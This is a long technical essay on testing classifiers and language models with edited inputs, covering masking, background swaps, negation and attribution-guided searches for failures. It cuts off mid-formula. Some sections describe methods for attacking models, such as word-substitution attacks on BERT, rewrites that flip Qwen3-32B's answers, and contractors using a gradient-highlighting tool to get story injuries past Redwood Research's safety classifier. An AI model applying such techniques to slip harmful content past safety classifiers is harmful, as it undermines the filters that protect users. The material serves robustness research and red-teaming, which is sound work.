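Changes too slight for a person to see can make an image classifier switch to an unrelated label. The altered image is very close to the original and has the same right answer, so the new label is a failure. But for a photo of a wolf in snow, this failure is little evidence of whether the classifier relies on the snow, because the change usually spreads over the whole picture, including the wolf. Even if the change were confined to the snow, the snow would still be there, and the classifier might be responding to the added pattern. Wachter and colleagues suggest that such altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as closeness.

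A small distance between two inputs doesn't guarantee that they have the same right answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also made two altered copies of a photograph of a goldfinch, one with the bird replaced by a pineapple and one with random noise added. Measured by the total size of the change, both copies are equally far from the original, but the noisy one still shows a goldfinch.

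They then tested a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of the test images correctly as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered digits by hand within that limit so that people usually read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the people on only 12% of these images. It was overstable because the guarantee relied on the assumption that changes of this size never alter the right answer.

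Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no simple formula can remove this difficulty in general. If some distance always placed inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different answers, anyone could solve the task by giving each new input the label of its nearest labelled example. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the task, so a tester has to work out the right answer for each edited copy.

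In language, too, adding "not" or "please" to a question changes it by one word, but only "not" changes the right answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with and without a negation. When the models had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Across all eight models, the figure ranged from 37% to 71%.

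These repeated answers are clear cases of overstability close to inputs that the models handled correctly. Any city except Madrid would correctly answer the negated question, so "Madrid" can be marked wrong even though there is no single right answer. The negated questions are weaker on naturalness. The researchers checked that they were grammatical and unambiguous, but people seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, so the models may have seen few such questions in training.

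Replacing a whole background, by contrast, changes many pixels but not the right answer. If the wolf fills a fifth of the picture, swapping the snow for grass changes four-fifths of the pixels, while swapping the wolf for a husky changes only one-fifth, so the husky picture is closer by pixel count. Counting the factors that changed, such as the animal, the background or the lighting, is more useful for testing what the model relies on. Replacing the snow then counts as one change if the wolf keeps its outline and the lighting still matches. Pasting the wolf onto a different patch of snow is a good control because it changes about as many pixels and leaves the same cut edges.

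### The off-distribution problem

Deleting or masking part of an input is easier than finding a natural replacement, but it creates an input that the model never learned to handle. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that because training hasn't taught the model how to respond to such inputs, its response depends partly on its random starting weights and on design choices. They reject the common objection that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input looked strange. For a given trained model, they reply, replacing the features is clearly what changed the output.

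They illustrate this with a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To score a word, a tester replaces it with a mask marker, a special symbol that stands for a missing word, and compares the model's outputs for the two. But the marker never appeared in the sentiment data, so the output for it doesn't reflect anything the model learned from that data. So although an error on a masked copy is a real error, it doesn't show that the model had learned to use the masked part as evidence.

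The effect can be large in images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a flatworm picture and ran ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the result. It output "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts they hid. The black squares look a little like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to the mask.

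Jain and colleagues hid the patches that LIME ranked highest and, as a control, separately hid patches chosen at random. ResNet-50's predictions changed about equally often in both cases, so the effect of hiding the top-ranked patches was not evidence that they mattered. LIME's scores were also unreliable, because LIME itself works by hiding patches. When the researchers ran LIME with eight different fill colours for the hidden patches, the top-ranked patches overlapped little more than random selections would.

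Two methods reduced the problem. A vision transformer processes a picture as a set of separate patches, so a tester can leave some out instead of painting over them. Leaving out the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the transformer's predictions more often than leaving out random ones. Retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the patches blacked out also helped.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, with ten training runs for each combination. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell, assuming that a smaller fall meant a more familiar input.

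| Method | What it does to a word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Stops the network from reading it | One of the two best |
| Mask marker | Puts the marker in its place | One of the two best |
| Deletion | Takes it out and closes the gap | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask on film reviews |
| Zero vector | Replaces its numerical representation with zeros | Up to 10.45 points below the mask marker on film reviews |
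| Averaging | Fills the gap with many likely words and averages the outputs | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The mask marker probably did well because it appears throughout the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa. The poor result for averaging is harder to interpret. When most of a sentence is missing, filling in likely words can change its meaning, so the original label may be wrong. Accuracy would then fall even if the new text closely resembled the model's training data.

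Their remedy is to train the model on such inputs too, which they call counterfactual training. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with words removed. After this training, the removal methods they retested differed very little.

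Counterfactual training also changed how important the removed words appeared. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, random search was used to find the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 points in models with counterfactual training. Some of the drop in ordinary models therefore probably occurred because the edited text was strange.

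Counterfactual training is most useful to developers who can adopt it from the start. A tester with a finished model would have to retrain it, and would then be testing a different model. The added examples might also change what the model relies on, since they reward it for guessing the label from whatever words remain.

### Rewriting the marked words

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and write a more natural copy of the input. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps so that a text fits a given label. They computed attributions for the model under study, masked the 10% of tokens (words or word fragments) with the highest scores, and had the editor fill the gaps to fit a different label. If the output of the model under study did not change, they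 masked another 10%, up to half the text.

To check whether the results were natural, they measured each text's probability under the model being studied. They counted a text as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of a sample of original texts. The table gives the share of edited film-review sentences that were off-distribution for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small general-purpose model. The ranges cover three attribution methods.

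| How they replaced the marked tokens | Off-distribution |
|---|---|
| Two smaller editors | 1.3–2.6% |
| Largest editor | 6.4–10.9% |
| Erasing | 19.9–81.4% |
| Attention mask | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask marker | 93.3–98.5% |

The two methods that did best in the 2021 comparison produced mostly off-distribution texts here, so a removal method that suits one model may not suit another. For a version of Gemma-2b that the researchers had fine-tuned on the reviews, less than 3% of each method's texts were off-distribution. The masked sentences may still have been unnatural, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's general knowledge of language, and the model may then no longer assign low probabilities to odd texts.

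The attribution scores helped the editor only in some cases. For the fine-tuned model on film-review sentences, the editor had to rewrite about 33% of the tokens when a simple gradient method chose them, compared with about 45% when they were chosen by integrated gradients or at random. For the instruction-tuned model on news articles, no method was consistently better than random choice.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh asked the editor for text that fits a new label, so a model's changed output may be correct. To find failures caused by oversensitivity, a tester would instead keep the original label and change only details that should not affect it, such as replacing "(AFP)" with another news agency in the headline about European shares. Someone still has to check the result, because a fluent edit can still change the correct label.

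### Comparing models

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) found that models of nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in how large an edit they can take before their output changes. They studied encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers called its representation, and trained a linear classifier on each one. They then moved each input's representation step by step towards the second most likely class, staying within a fixed radius, until the label changed or the search ran out of steps.

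The table compares two vision encoders, ResNet-50 and ViT, on three kinds of picture. The success rate is the share of searches that changed the label.

| Pictures | Gap in accuracy | Gap in success rate | Gap in average distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 1 point | 53 points | 0.38 |
| Handwritten digits | 1 point | 65 points | 0.23 |
| Chest X-rays | 1 point | 27 points | 0.16 |

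Differences in units between the encoders may explain part of these gaps. The researchers used the same radius and step size for both, but a distance of 1 is not necessarily comparable across their representations. The average distance also includes searches that never changed the label.

Another experiment avoids the problem of units by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the linear classifier from new random starting weights. With ViT on handwritten digits, accuracy varied by 1 point between runs, while the success rate varied by 22 points. With BERT on film reviews, accuracy was the same to the nearest point, but the success rate varied by 33 points. This effect differed a lot between datasets and was only 6 points for ViT on chest X-rays.

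The explanation lies in where the classifier places its decision boundary, the line between one label and another. Gemou and colleagues estimate the distance to it as

distance ≈ |g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖,

where z is the representation and g is the gap between the two highest class scores. If the gap is 2 and it can shrink by at most 0.5 per unit of movement, the boundary is 4 units away. This distance predicted the success of a search much better than accuracy did. Adding the distance to known examples of the target class improved the prediction further.

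Two models can therefore rely on the background equally but differ in how easily their outputs change, as the two versions of the toy cow classifier did. Gemou and colleagues also experimented only on representations, and a given representation may not correspond to any real picture. Their results are a reason to be cautious about using distance as a yardstick, but they don't measure how often natural edits cause errors.

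Failures right at the boundary may also be specific to one training run. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of one network's counterfactual inputs on other networks that differed only in their random starting weights or in a single training example. Up to 94% of the inputs no longer produced the intended output. Moving further from the original input did not reliably fix this, because a deep network's boundary bends, and a point that moves away from one part of it can approach another.

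Edits tuned to one deployed model are fine for finding its errors, since an error counts whether or not another model shares it. A fair comparison between models needs edits tuned to neither, which is why Gardner and colleagues had their experts write edits without consulting a model. A tester can run both models on the same edited inputs and compare how much more often each one fails on the main edits than on the controls. Repeating this over several training runs would show whether a difference comes from the model's design or from chance.

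## How attributions guide the search

A program can try thousands of edited copies of each input, while a person editing by hand can try only a few, but the number of possible edits grows too fast for even a program to try them all. An attribution ranks the parts of the input, which helps the program choose where to start.

For text, a search for oversensitivity works like this:

1. Start with an input that the model handles correctly and compute an attribution for its output.
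2. Rank the tokens by score and take the top few, leaving out any that should affect the right answer.
3. List plausible substitutes for each of them, for example by having a language model fill the gap.
4. Run the model on every copy that contains one of the substitutes.
5. Discard the copies whose right answer has changed. Of the rest, keep the one where the model gives the right answer the lowest probability.
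6. If the model gets this copy wrong, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with it.

Suppose a classifier gives a headline about share prices in Frankfurt a 0.90 probability of being business news. The news agency's name and the city have the highest attribution scores among the words that should not matter. Swapping the agency for another lowers the probability to 0.70, more than any other single swap, so the search keeps the changed headline. In the next round, swapping "Frankfurt" for "Munich" lowers it to 0.45, and the output changes to "sport". This is a failure because the headline is still about share prices, and perhaps neither swap would have caused it alone.

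Step 5 matters more here than in a single test. The easiest way to make "business" less likely is to change the headline's topic, so a search that skips this step will tend to select copies whose topic has changed. Software can do part of the checking. Chen and Besenk had people review their edited texts, and 94.7% of those that had passed the automatic test of meaning kept their original label. However, the test also rejected many texts that people considered valid.

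### Counting the runs

Suppose the input has n = 60 tokens, each with s = 50 plausible substitutes. Changing k tokens at once gives C(n, k) × sᵏ possible edited copies, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n.

| Tokens changed | Runs with all 60 tokens | Runs with the top five | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3,000 | 250 | 12 |
| Two | 4,425,000 | 25,000 | 177 |
| Three | about 4.3 billion | 1,250,000 | 3,422 |

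The algorithm above settles on one edit before looking for the next, so it doesn't try every pair. Two rounds over all 60 tokens take 3,000 + 2,950 = 5,950 runs. Two rounds over only the top five tokens, keeping the same five in both, take 250 + 200 = 450. Most of the reduction from 4.4 million therefore comes from working one edit at a time, and using the attribution cuts the number of runs by a further factor of 13.

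Searching one edit at a time can miss a pair of edits that causes a failure only in combination. Trying all 25,000 pairs of edits among the top five tokens would find such a pair if both edited tokens are among those five. That many runs is often feasible when the 4.4 million needed to cover every pair in the input are not.

Ranking the tokens also takes computation. Occlusion needs one run per token, which would raise the first round from 250 runs to 310. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) describes an attack that ranks words by deleting them one at a time. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) reports that ranking them by gradient instead made this attack about twice as fast.

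### When the decisive token is not in the top five

If only one of the 3,000 single edits makes the model fail, and its token ranks eighth, the 250 runs on the top five tokens will miss it. A tester who stops there may wrongly conclude that the model is reliable around this input. Widening the search to the top ten tokens would find the failure in at most 500 runs.

A decisive token can rank low because another token has the same effect. If a news agency's name appears at both ends of an article and either mention is enough to produce the output, removing just one doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both a score near zero. Recomputing the attribution after each edit helps only after the search happens to change one of the mentions.

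A tester can also carry on through the other 55 tokens when the top five yield nothing. A bad ranking then costs time but doesn't hide the failure. Let p be the probability that the decisive token is in the top five. The search takes 125.5 runs on average if it is and 1,625.5 if it isn't, so

expected runs = 125.5p + 1,625.5(1 − p).

Trying the edits in random order takes 1,500.5 runs on average. The guided search is faster whenever p exceeds 5/60, or about 8%, the probability that five random tokens include the decisive one. If p is 50%, the guided search takes 875.5 runs on average. If p is 20%, it takes 1,325.5, a saving of only 12%. Ranking by occlusion adds 60 runs and raises the break-even point to about 12%.

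This arithmetic supports the view that low-confidence explanations are good enough to guide a search. The explanation is only used to choose which inputs to try, and running the model shows whether it fails on them. A poor choice wastes some runs but can't produce a false failure, provided someone checks the correct answer for each input. Arguing that a model has no failures, however, would require confidence that the explanation is complete.

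*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly suggests that tracing outputs back to inputs could help people who deliberately look for bad behaviour find the features responsible, and so work faster. But an explanation speeds up the search only if it does better than chance. In the test by Jain and colleagues, LIME's ranking for ResNet-50 did not, so it would have been useless as a guide. Experiments are needed to measure how much a typical attribution helps.

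### Ranked and random word choice

Early comparisons of ranked and random word choice came from attacks that swap words for similar ones until a text classifier's output changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports a large benefit from ranking. When the attack picked words at random, BERT's accuracy after the attack was more than 45% higher on all three datasets. *LimeAttack* (2023) reports a smaller benefit. Replacing its LIME ranking with random choice lowered the success rate by 9% on one set of film reviews and 6% on another, and slightly increased the number of runs.

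In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) attacked a BERT model that classifies film reviews, with and without strict limits on which substitutes the attack could use. They found almost no benefit in some conditions.

| Substitutes | How the attack chose words | Success | Average runs | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close synonyms only | Ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 30.2 | 11.7% |
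| Close synonyms only | Random order | 16.8% | 12.5 | 12.9% |
| Any of the 50 nearest words | Ranked by deletion | 99.8% | 147.5 | 16.4% |
| Any of the 50 nearest words | Random order | 99.6% | 172.8 | 20.2% |
| Any of the 50 nearest words | Random words and substitutes, repeated | 98.7% | 15.9 | 37.5% |

When only close synonyms were allowed, the average word had fewer than one permitted substitute. The attack could quickly try every option, so ranking the words took more time than it saved. With 50 substitutes per word, ranking reduced the number of runs by about 15% compared with a random order.

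Random trial and error was far quicker still, but it changed more than twice as many words. So the main benefit of ranking here was smaller edits, which matter to a tester who wants failures close to the original input. The attacks with 50 substitutes also did not check whether their edits preserved the review's meaning. A review with over a third of its words replaced may well have a different correct answer, so many of these successful attacks may not be failures of the model.

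The different rules probably explain why the 2019 result was so much larger. That experiment fixed the share of words changed, so an attack that chose the wrong words could not compensate by changing more of them. The attacks by Berger and colleagues could continue through the whole review. Ranking matters most when the tester can make only a few edits and has many substitutes to choose from.

### People searching with a tool

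In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They then paid contractors to find injuries that the classifier would miss, and gave them a tool that combined an attribution with ranked substitutes.

The contractors started with a text that described an injury and edited it until the classifier's injury score fell below 0.05. Yellow highlighting marked the tokens where the gradient of the score was largest. Clicking a token listed substitutes from a language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The contractors chose the edits and judged whether the text still described an injury, and other people checked their judgment.

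The researchers retrained the classifier on the failures from several rounds of such attacks, which made it harder to fool. They then timed how long contractors took to find failures in the baseline and retrained classifiers, with and without the tool. The table gives the average minutes per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool | Time saved |
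|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) | 35% |
| Hardened | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) | 41% |

The experiment switched the whole tool on or off, so it can't show how much of the 35% saving came from the highlighting. Ziegler and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of the substitution feature, and leave comparing the different aids to future work. The list of substitutes probably accounts for much of the saving, since it shows the measured effect of each swap, while the highlighting only estimates which tokens are worth changing. The list is itself a form of editing and rerunning, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation improves on that method.

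An earlier version of the paper suggested a much larger effect. In an informal trial, Ziegler and colleagues had one contractor attack a partly hardened classifier. The contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in three and a half hours without it, about a tenfold difference. One failure is too few to estimate the rate without the tool, and the difference in the later experiment was only a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

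The contractors also tended to submit borderline cases. Reviewers confirmed an injury in only 40% of the submitted texts when the contractors began using the tool, and in 70% by the end. In a sample of ten failures of the hardened classifier, the one that a researcher judged most serious only implied that a character's father had already died. The most serious one for the baseline classifier referred directly to the loss of a hand. Time per failure is an incomplete measure of a search tool because failures may differ in quality.

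### Automated searches with a random baseline

*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) compares a guided search with a random one on a classifier for film reviews, a classifier for handwritten digits, and a network that steers a simulated car. All three systems are small by current standards. The digit test represents each digit as a curve defined by control points, and the search moves one point at a time until the classifier misreads the digit.

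The program XMutant picks a point with a probability that depends on the attribution around it. Some versions also move the point towards the area with the highest attribution. The baseline program, DeepJanus, picks the point and the direction at random. XMutant has no top-five cut-off, so it can still choose a point with low attribution around it, which makes a poor ranking less damaging.

At best, XMutant found 208% more failures than DeepJanus for film reviews, 125% more for digits and 27% more for driving. In the driving test, the search changed the shape of the road, and a failure meant the car left the road. XMutant's reported speedup of up to seven times is based on failures per iteration, so it leaves out the time needed to compute the attributions.

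Human assessors judged that about 70% of XMutant's failure-inducing inputs had kept their original label, so not all the extra failures were real. If that share applies to the digits, and every digit from DeepJanus kept its label, XMutant's advantage would fall from 125% to about 58%. That is still a clear benefit, and the estimate is cautious because random changes can also turn one digit into another.

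Chen and Besenk found a much smaller benefit over random choice, less than one percentage point when a language model deleted or softened a word. When the language model inserted a distracting word instead, 2.76% of guided edits and 2.67% of random edits caused a failure, a difference too small to show any benefit.

In the headline result, guided testing with language-model edits found 2.30 times as many failures as simpler edits, such as deleting a word or adding one at the start. Language-model edits at randomly chosen words would have found about 2.04 times as many, so the attribution accounts for only a small part of the gain.

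The number of edits may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Chen and Besenk made one edit to each text, while XMutant made up to 1,000 to each digit, so a small advantage in each edit could add up.

The quality of the substitutes matters as well as the choice of word. Each language-model edit took 4.71 seconds to produce and check, compared with 0.22 seconds for the simpler edits. At these rates, deleting words produces a failure that passes the automatic filter about every 15 seconds, and the language model produces one about every 102 seconds. But human reviewers considered only 19.3% of the deletions both fluent and faithful to the original label, compared with 74.1% of the language model's deletions and softenings. Counting only what the filter accepts would therefore overrate deletion.

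*FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attributions help a language model write counterfactuals. The researchers computed attributions on a small BERT classifier and gave the highest-scoring words to a larger model, which rewrote the text to fit a different label. The new label was often meant to be correct for the rewritten text, so a change of output indicated a successful rewrite rather than a classifier failure.

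When Qwen2.5-72B rewrote news articles, the listed words raised the success rate by 2 to 4.5 points for integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP (a method related to LIME). For the plain gradient, they raised it from 41.5% to 77%. But those rewrites changed about as many words as the original text contained, compared with about a third for the other methods, so they succeeded partly because the edits were much larger. On film reviews, the listed words changed the success rate by at most 2.5 points.

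Wang and colleagues also report that the attribution methods that best reflected what influenced the model tended to produce better counterfactuals. This is only weak evidence against the view that a low-confidence explanation is good enough, because they compared just four methods. Two rankings of four items match by chance one time in 24, and checking several measures on two datasets gave more chances for a match. The evidence so far suggests that a rough attribution ranking can help a search, but doesn't show how much a more accurate one would add.

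### Scoring whole rewrites

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for rewrites of multiple-choice exam questions that would make Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer language model, switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The rewrites were supposed to keep the meaning of the question. They guided the search with a score taken from inside the model, and did not look at the model's answers to the rewrites until the search was over.

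The score combines three quantities:

- M is the model's margin on the original question, meaning the gap between its raw score for the right option and its highest raw score for a wrong one.
- D is the distance between the model's activations for the original and for the rewrite, at layer 52.
- G is the same distance at layer 54, divided by D. It shows whether the difference grows or shrinks between the two layers.

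After putting the three on a common scale, the researchers estimate the risk of failure as

log-odds of failure = β₀ + β_M M + β_D D + β_G G.

The weights β were fitted to the results of earlier rewrites. A large margin lowers the estimated risk, while a large or growing distance raises it.

The search covered 241 new questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, it kept four rewrites. In each of three further rounds, it produced up to six variations on every kept rewrite, removed those that an automatic check rejected, scored the rest and again kept four. It scored 25,691 candidates in all. For comparison, the researchers set aside two rewrites with low estimated risk for each question.

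| Rewrites | Number | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk controls | 482 | 2.49% |
| Kept at the start | 964 | 12.55% |
| Kept after round 1 | 964 | 15.66% |
| Kept after round 2 | 964 | 18.05% |
| Kept after round 3 | 964 | 20.02% |

The final rewrites failed eight times as often as the controls, which is strong evidence that the score predicts failures. But the researchers chose the controls for their low risk, so the guided search was not necessarily eight times as effective as an unguided one. Earlier rewrites of other questions, which nobody had selected by score, provide a rough benchmark. They failed 8.06% of the time, and the final rewrites failed about two and a half times as often.

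The rise from 12.55% to 20.02% is also hard to interpret. Each round rewrote the question again, and repeated rewriting might cause more failures even without a score to guide it. A better comparison would run the same number of rounds but keep rewrites at random. The automatic check may also have let through some rewrites that changed the right answer.

The score still helped predict failures among the final rewrites, which had all gone through the same selection. It ranked a failing rewrite as riskier than a non-failing one 88.6% of the time. The margin on the original question alone did so 70.9% of the time, so the score reflected more than the difficulty of the original question.

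An input attribution ranks the tokens of the original input before anyone edits them, so it can suggest what to change. The score of Hu and colleagues instead rates a complete rewrite and doesn't show which word made it risky. When the researchers grouped the rewrites by kind of change, they found no new type that reliably caused failures. Their search found individual failures but didn't suggest a feature to test next.

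An attribution can reduce the number of copies that a tester has to run, whereas the internal score needs a run through 54 of the model's 64 layers for every rewrite. Finishing that run would reveal the answer, so the score saves very little on multiple-choice questions, where checking an answer is trivial. It could save more where a person has to judge each answer, but Hu and colleagues tested the search only on multiple-choice questions.

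## Testing for reliance on background features

A search can find a failure without revealing what the model relied on. A tester who already suspects a particular feature, such as a caption or the scenery behind an animal, can test for it directly. Most of the examples come from image classifiers. Some of the features got into the training data by accident, and researchers planted others so they would know what a good test should find.

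### A source tag on horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches, and the other was a deep neural network. Both recognised horses about as well as the best systems of the time.

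The researchers computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the model layer by layer. Each unit shares out its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output.

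The deep network's highest scores were on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were, in some pictures, on a small tag in the lower left corner naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which was distinctive of that category, and nobody had noticed this before.

The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" output. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car", which was correct, to "horse". The deep network's output hardly changed when they cut out the tag, so damage to the picture probably doesn't explain the Fisher vector classifier's response. Cutting out a different part of the picture as a control would have been a stricter check.

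Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

Looking through thousands of heat maps takes too long for most people, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps by similarity. SpRAy produced four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one group, the scores lay on a horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two, they centred on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

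SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network, which had seemed sound on the horse pictures. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing the problem.

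### Swapping whole backgrounds

A source tag is easy to remove cleanly, but replacing the scenery around an object is messier. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much of the resulting loss in accuracy comes from the editing itself. They used nine broad categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 450 test pictures in each. They cut out the object and pasted it onto a background from another picture, either of the same category or of a random one. The editing is the same in both cases, so the reliance on scenery is

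background gap = accuracy on same-category backgrounds − accuracy on random backgrounds.

The value of this control is clearest for two classifiers that share one design, ResNet-50, but differ in their training pictures.

| Training pictures | Original | Same-category background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| The nine categories only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

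Both classifiers score about 20 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original pictures, so they appear to rely on scenery equally. The same-category control shows that most of the first classifier's loss comes from the cutting and pasting, while most of the second's comes from the wrong scenery. The gap between the control and random backgrounds may still understate reliance on scenery, because a same-category background can also be unfamiliar. For example, a gull pasted into a forest still has a "bird" background.

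Xiao and colleagues found that the gap was 6 to 14 points for models trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for models trained on the nine categories. They could not explain the difference. Neither ImageNet's larger number of pictures nor its finer categories seemed to account for it.

A search for the worst background for each object found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier output the background's category instead of the object's. One insect background caused this error for 52% of the objects that were not insects. The 87.5% figure is high partly because the search tried each object on many backgrounds and counted it if any one of them caused the error.

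Training on randomly swapped backgrounds reduced the problem. It raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on the original pictures. On two example pictures, the heat maps also shifted towards the object, as they should if they reflect what the model relies on.

Image classifiers still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP. They ranked the backgrounds by how closely their original category resembled the object's, rather than comparing matching backgrounds with random ones. Accuracy fell steadily as the resemblance weakened, by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant backgrounds. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible pasting edges.

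For a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes of human surroundings, accuracy went against the average trend and rose as the object became less related to the scene. The curves also changed shape when resemblance was measured by word meanings instead of the internal weights of ten image classifiers, which Bersch and colleagues used. A tester with time for only a few swaps should therefore start with natural scenes that classifiers associate with very different objects.

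With the object erased, six representative models still output its exact category for 13.3% of the pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Their wrong first answers were often closely related categories.

### A planted background and the people who judged it

With ordinary training data, nobody can be sure what a classifier has learned, so it is hard to tell whether a heat map is right. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, avoided this problem by building a shortcut into the training data. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so it had learned to tell the backgrounds apart.

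They then computed attributions with 15 methods and compared each map with two ideal maps. The strict ideal map put all the attribution on the background. The relaxed one weighted the background by the attribution the same method gave to the scenery without an animal. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the relaxed map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, while random maps scored close to zero.

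This is good evidence that the maps picked up the planted background, though the relaxed comparison is generous because each method partly determines the target it is scored against. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, had the highest score on the relaxed comparison (0.98) but almost the lowest on the strict one (0.075). Most of the other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the strict comparison.

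Adebayo and colleagues next checked whether people could use such maps. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the classifier's predictions and heat maps. They then rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for three of the conditions.

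| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training pictures | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the picture. With each type of map, most participants noticed that the maps for the classifier with planted backgrounds did not highlight the part they expected. But their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended that classifier. With integrated gradients, its median rating was no lower than the normal classifier's.

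Someone viewing a heat map has to decide how much brightness on the bamboo is too much, since a useful classifier may also respond a little to scenery. They also have to trust the attribution method and guess whether the highlighted bamboo will ever cause a mistake. A counterfactual test avoids these judgments by changing the background and checking the output. If a tester moves a dog from bamboo to sky and the output becomes "bird", the classifier has clearly made a mistake. If this happens to 90 dogs in 100, but to only 3 in 100 when the tester moves them to a different bamboo forest, the result also shows how serious the problem is.

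The 97% score shows that the background is enough to determine the output when there is no animal. But bird and sky always appeared together in the training pictures, so the classifier could have learned to use both. This test is still needed because only a picture in which the animal and background conflict, such as a dog against the sky, shows which one determines the output.

Participants would probably have found such a test more persuasive. They firmly rejected the classifier trained on mislabelled pictures, mainly because of its wrong predictions rather than its heat maps. A counterfactual test reveals wrong predictions by a classifier that looks accurate on ordinary pictures. The study did not include edited pictures, so this claim about participants is an inference.

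### Changing one property by degrees

Cutting and pasting works for objects and scenery but not for properties such as the colour of an animal's fur. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use an image-editing model that follows written instructions. By raising the strength of the instruction in small steps, they produce a series of pictures in which, for example, a dog's fur gradually darkens. They run the classifier on each picture and calculate

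score = (1/n) Σₖ |∂F/∂X at step k|,

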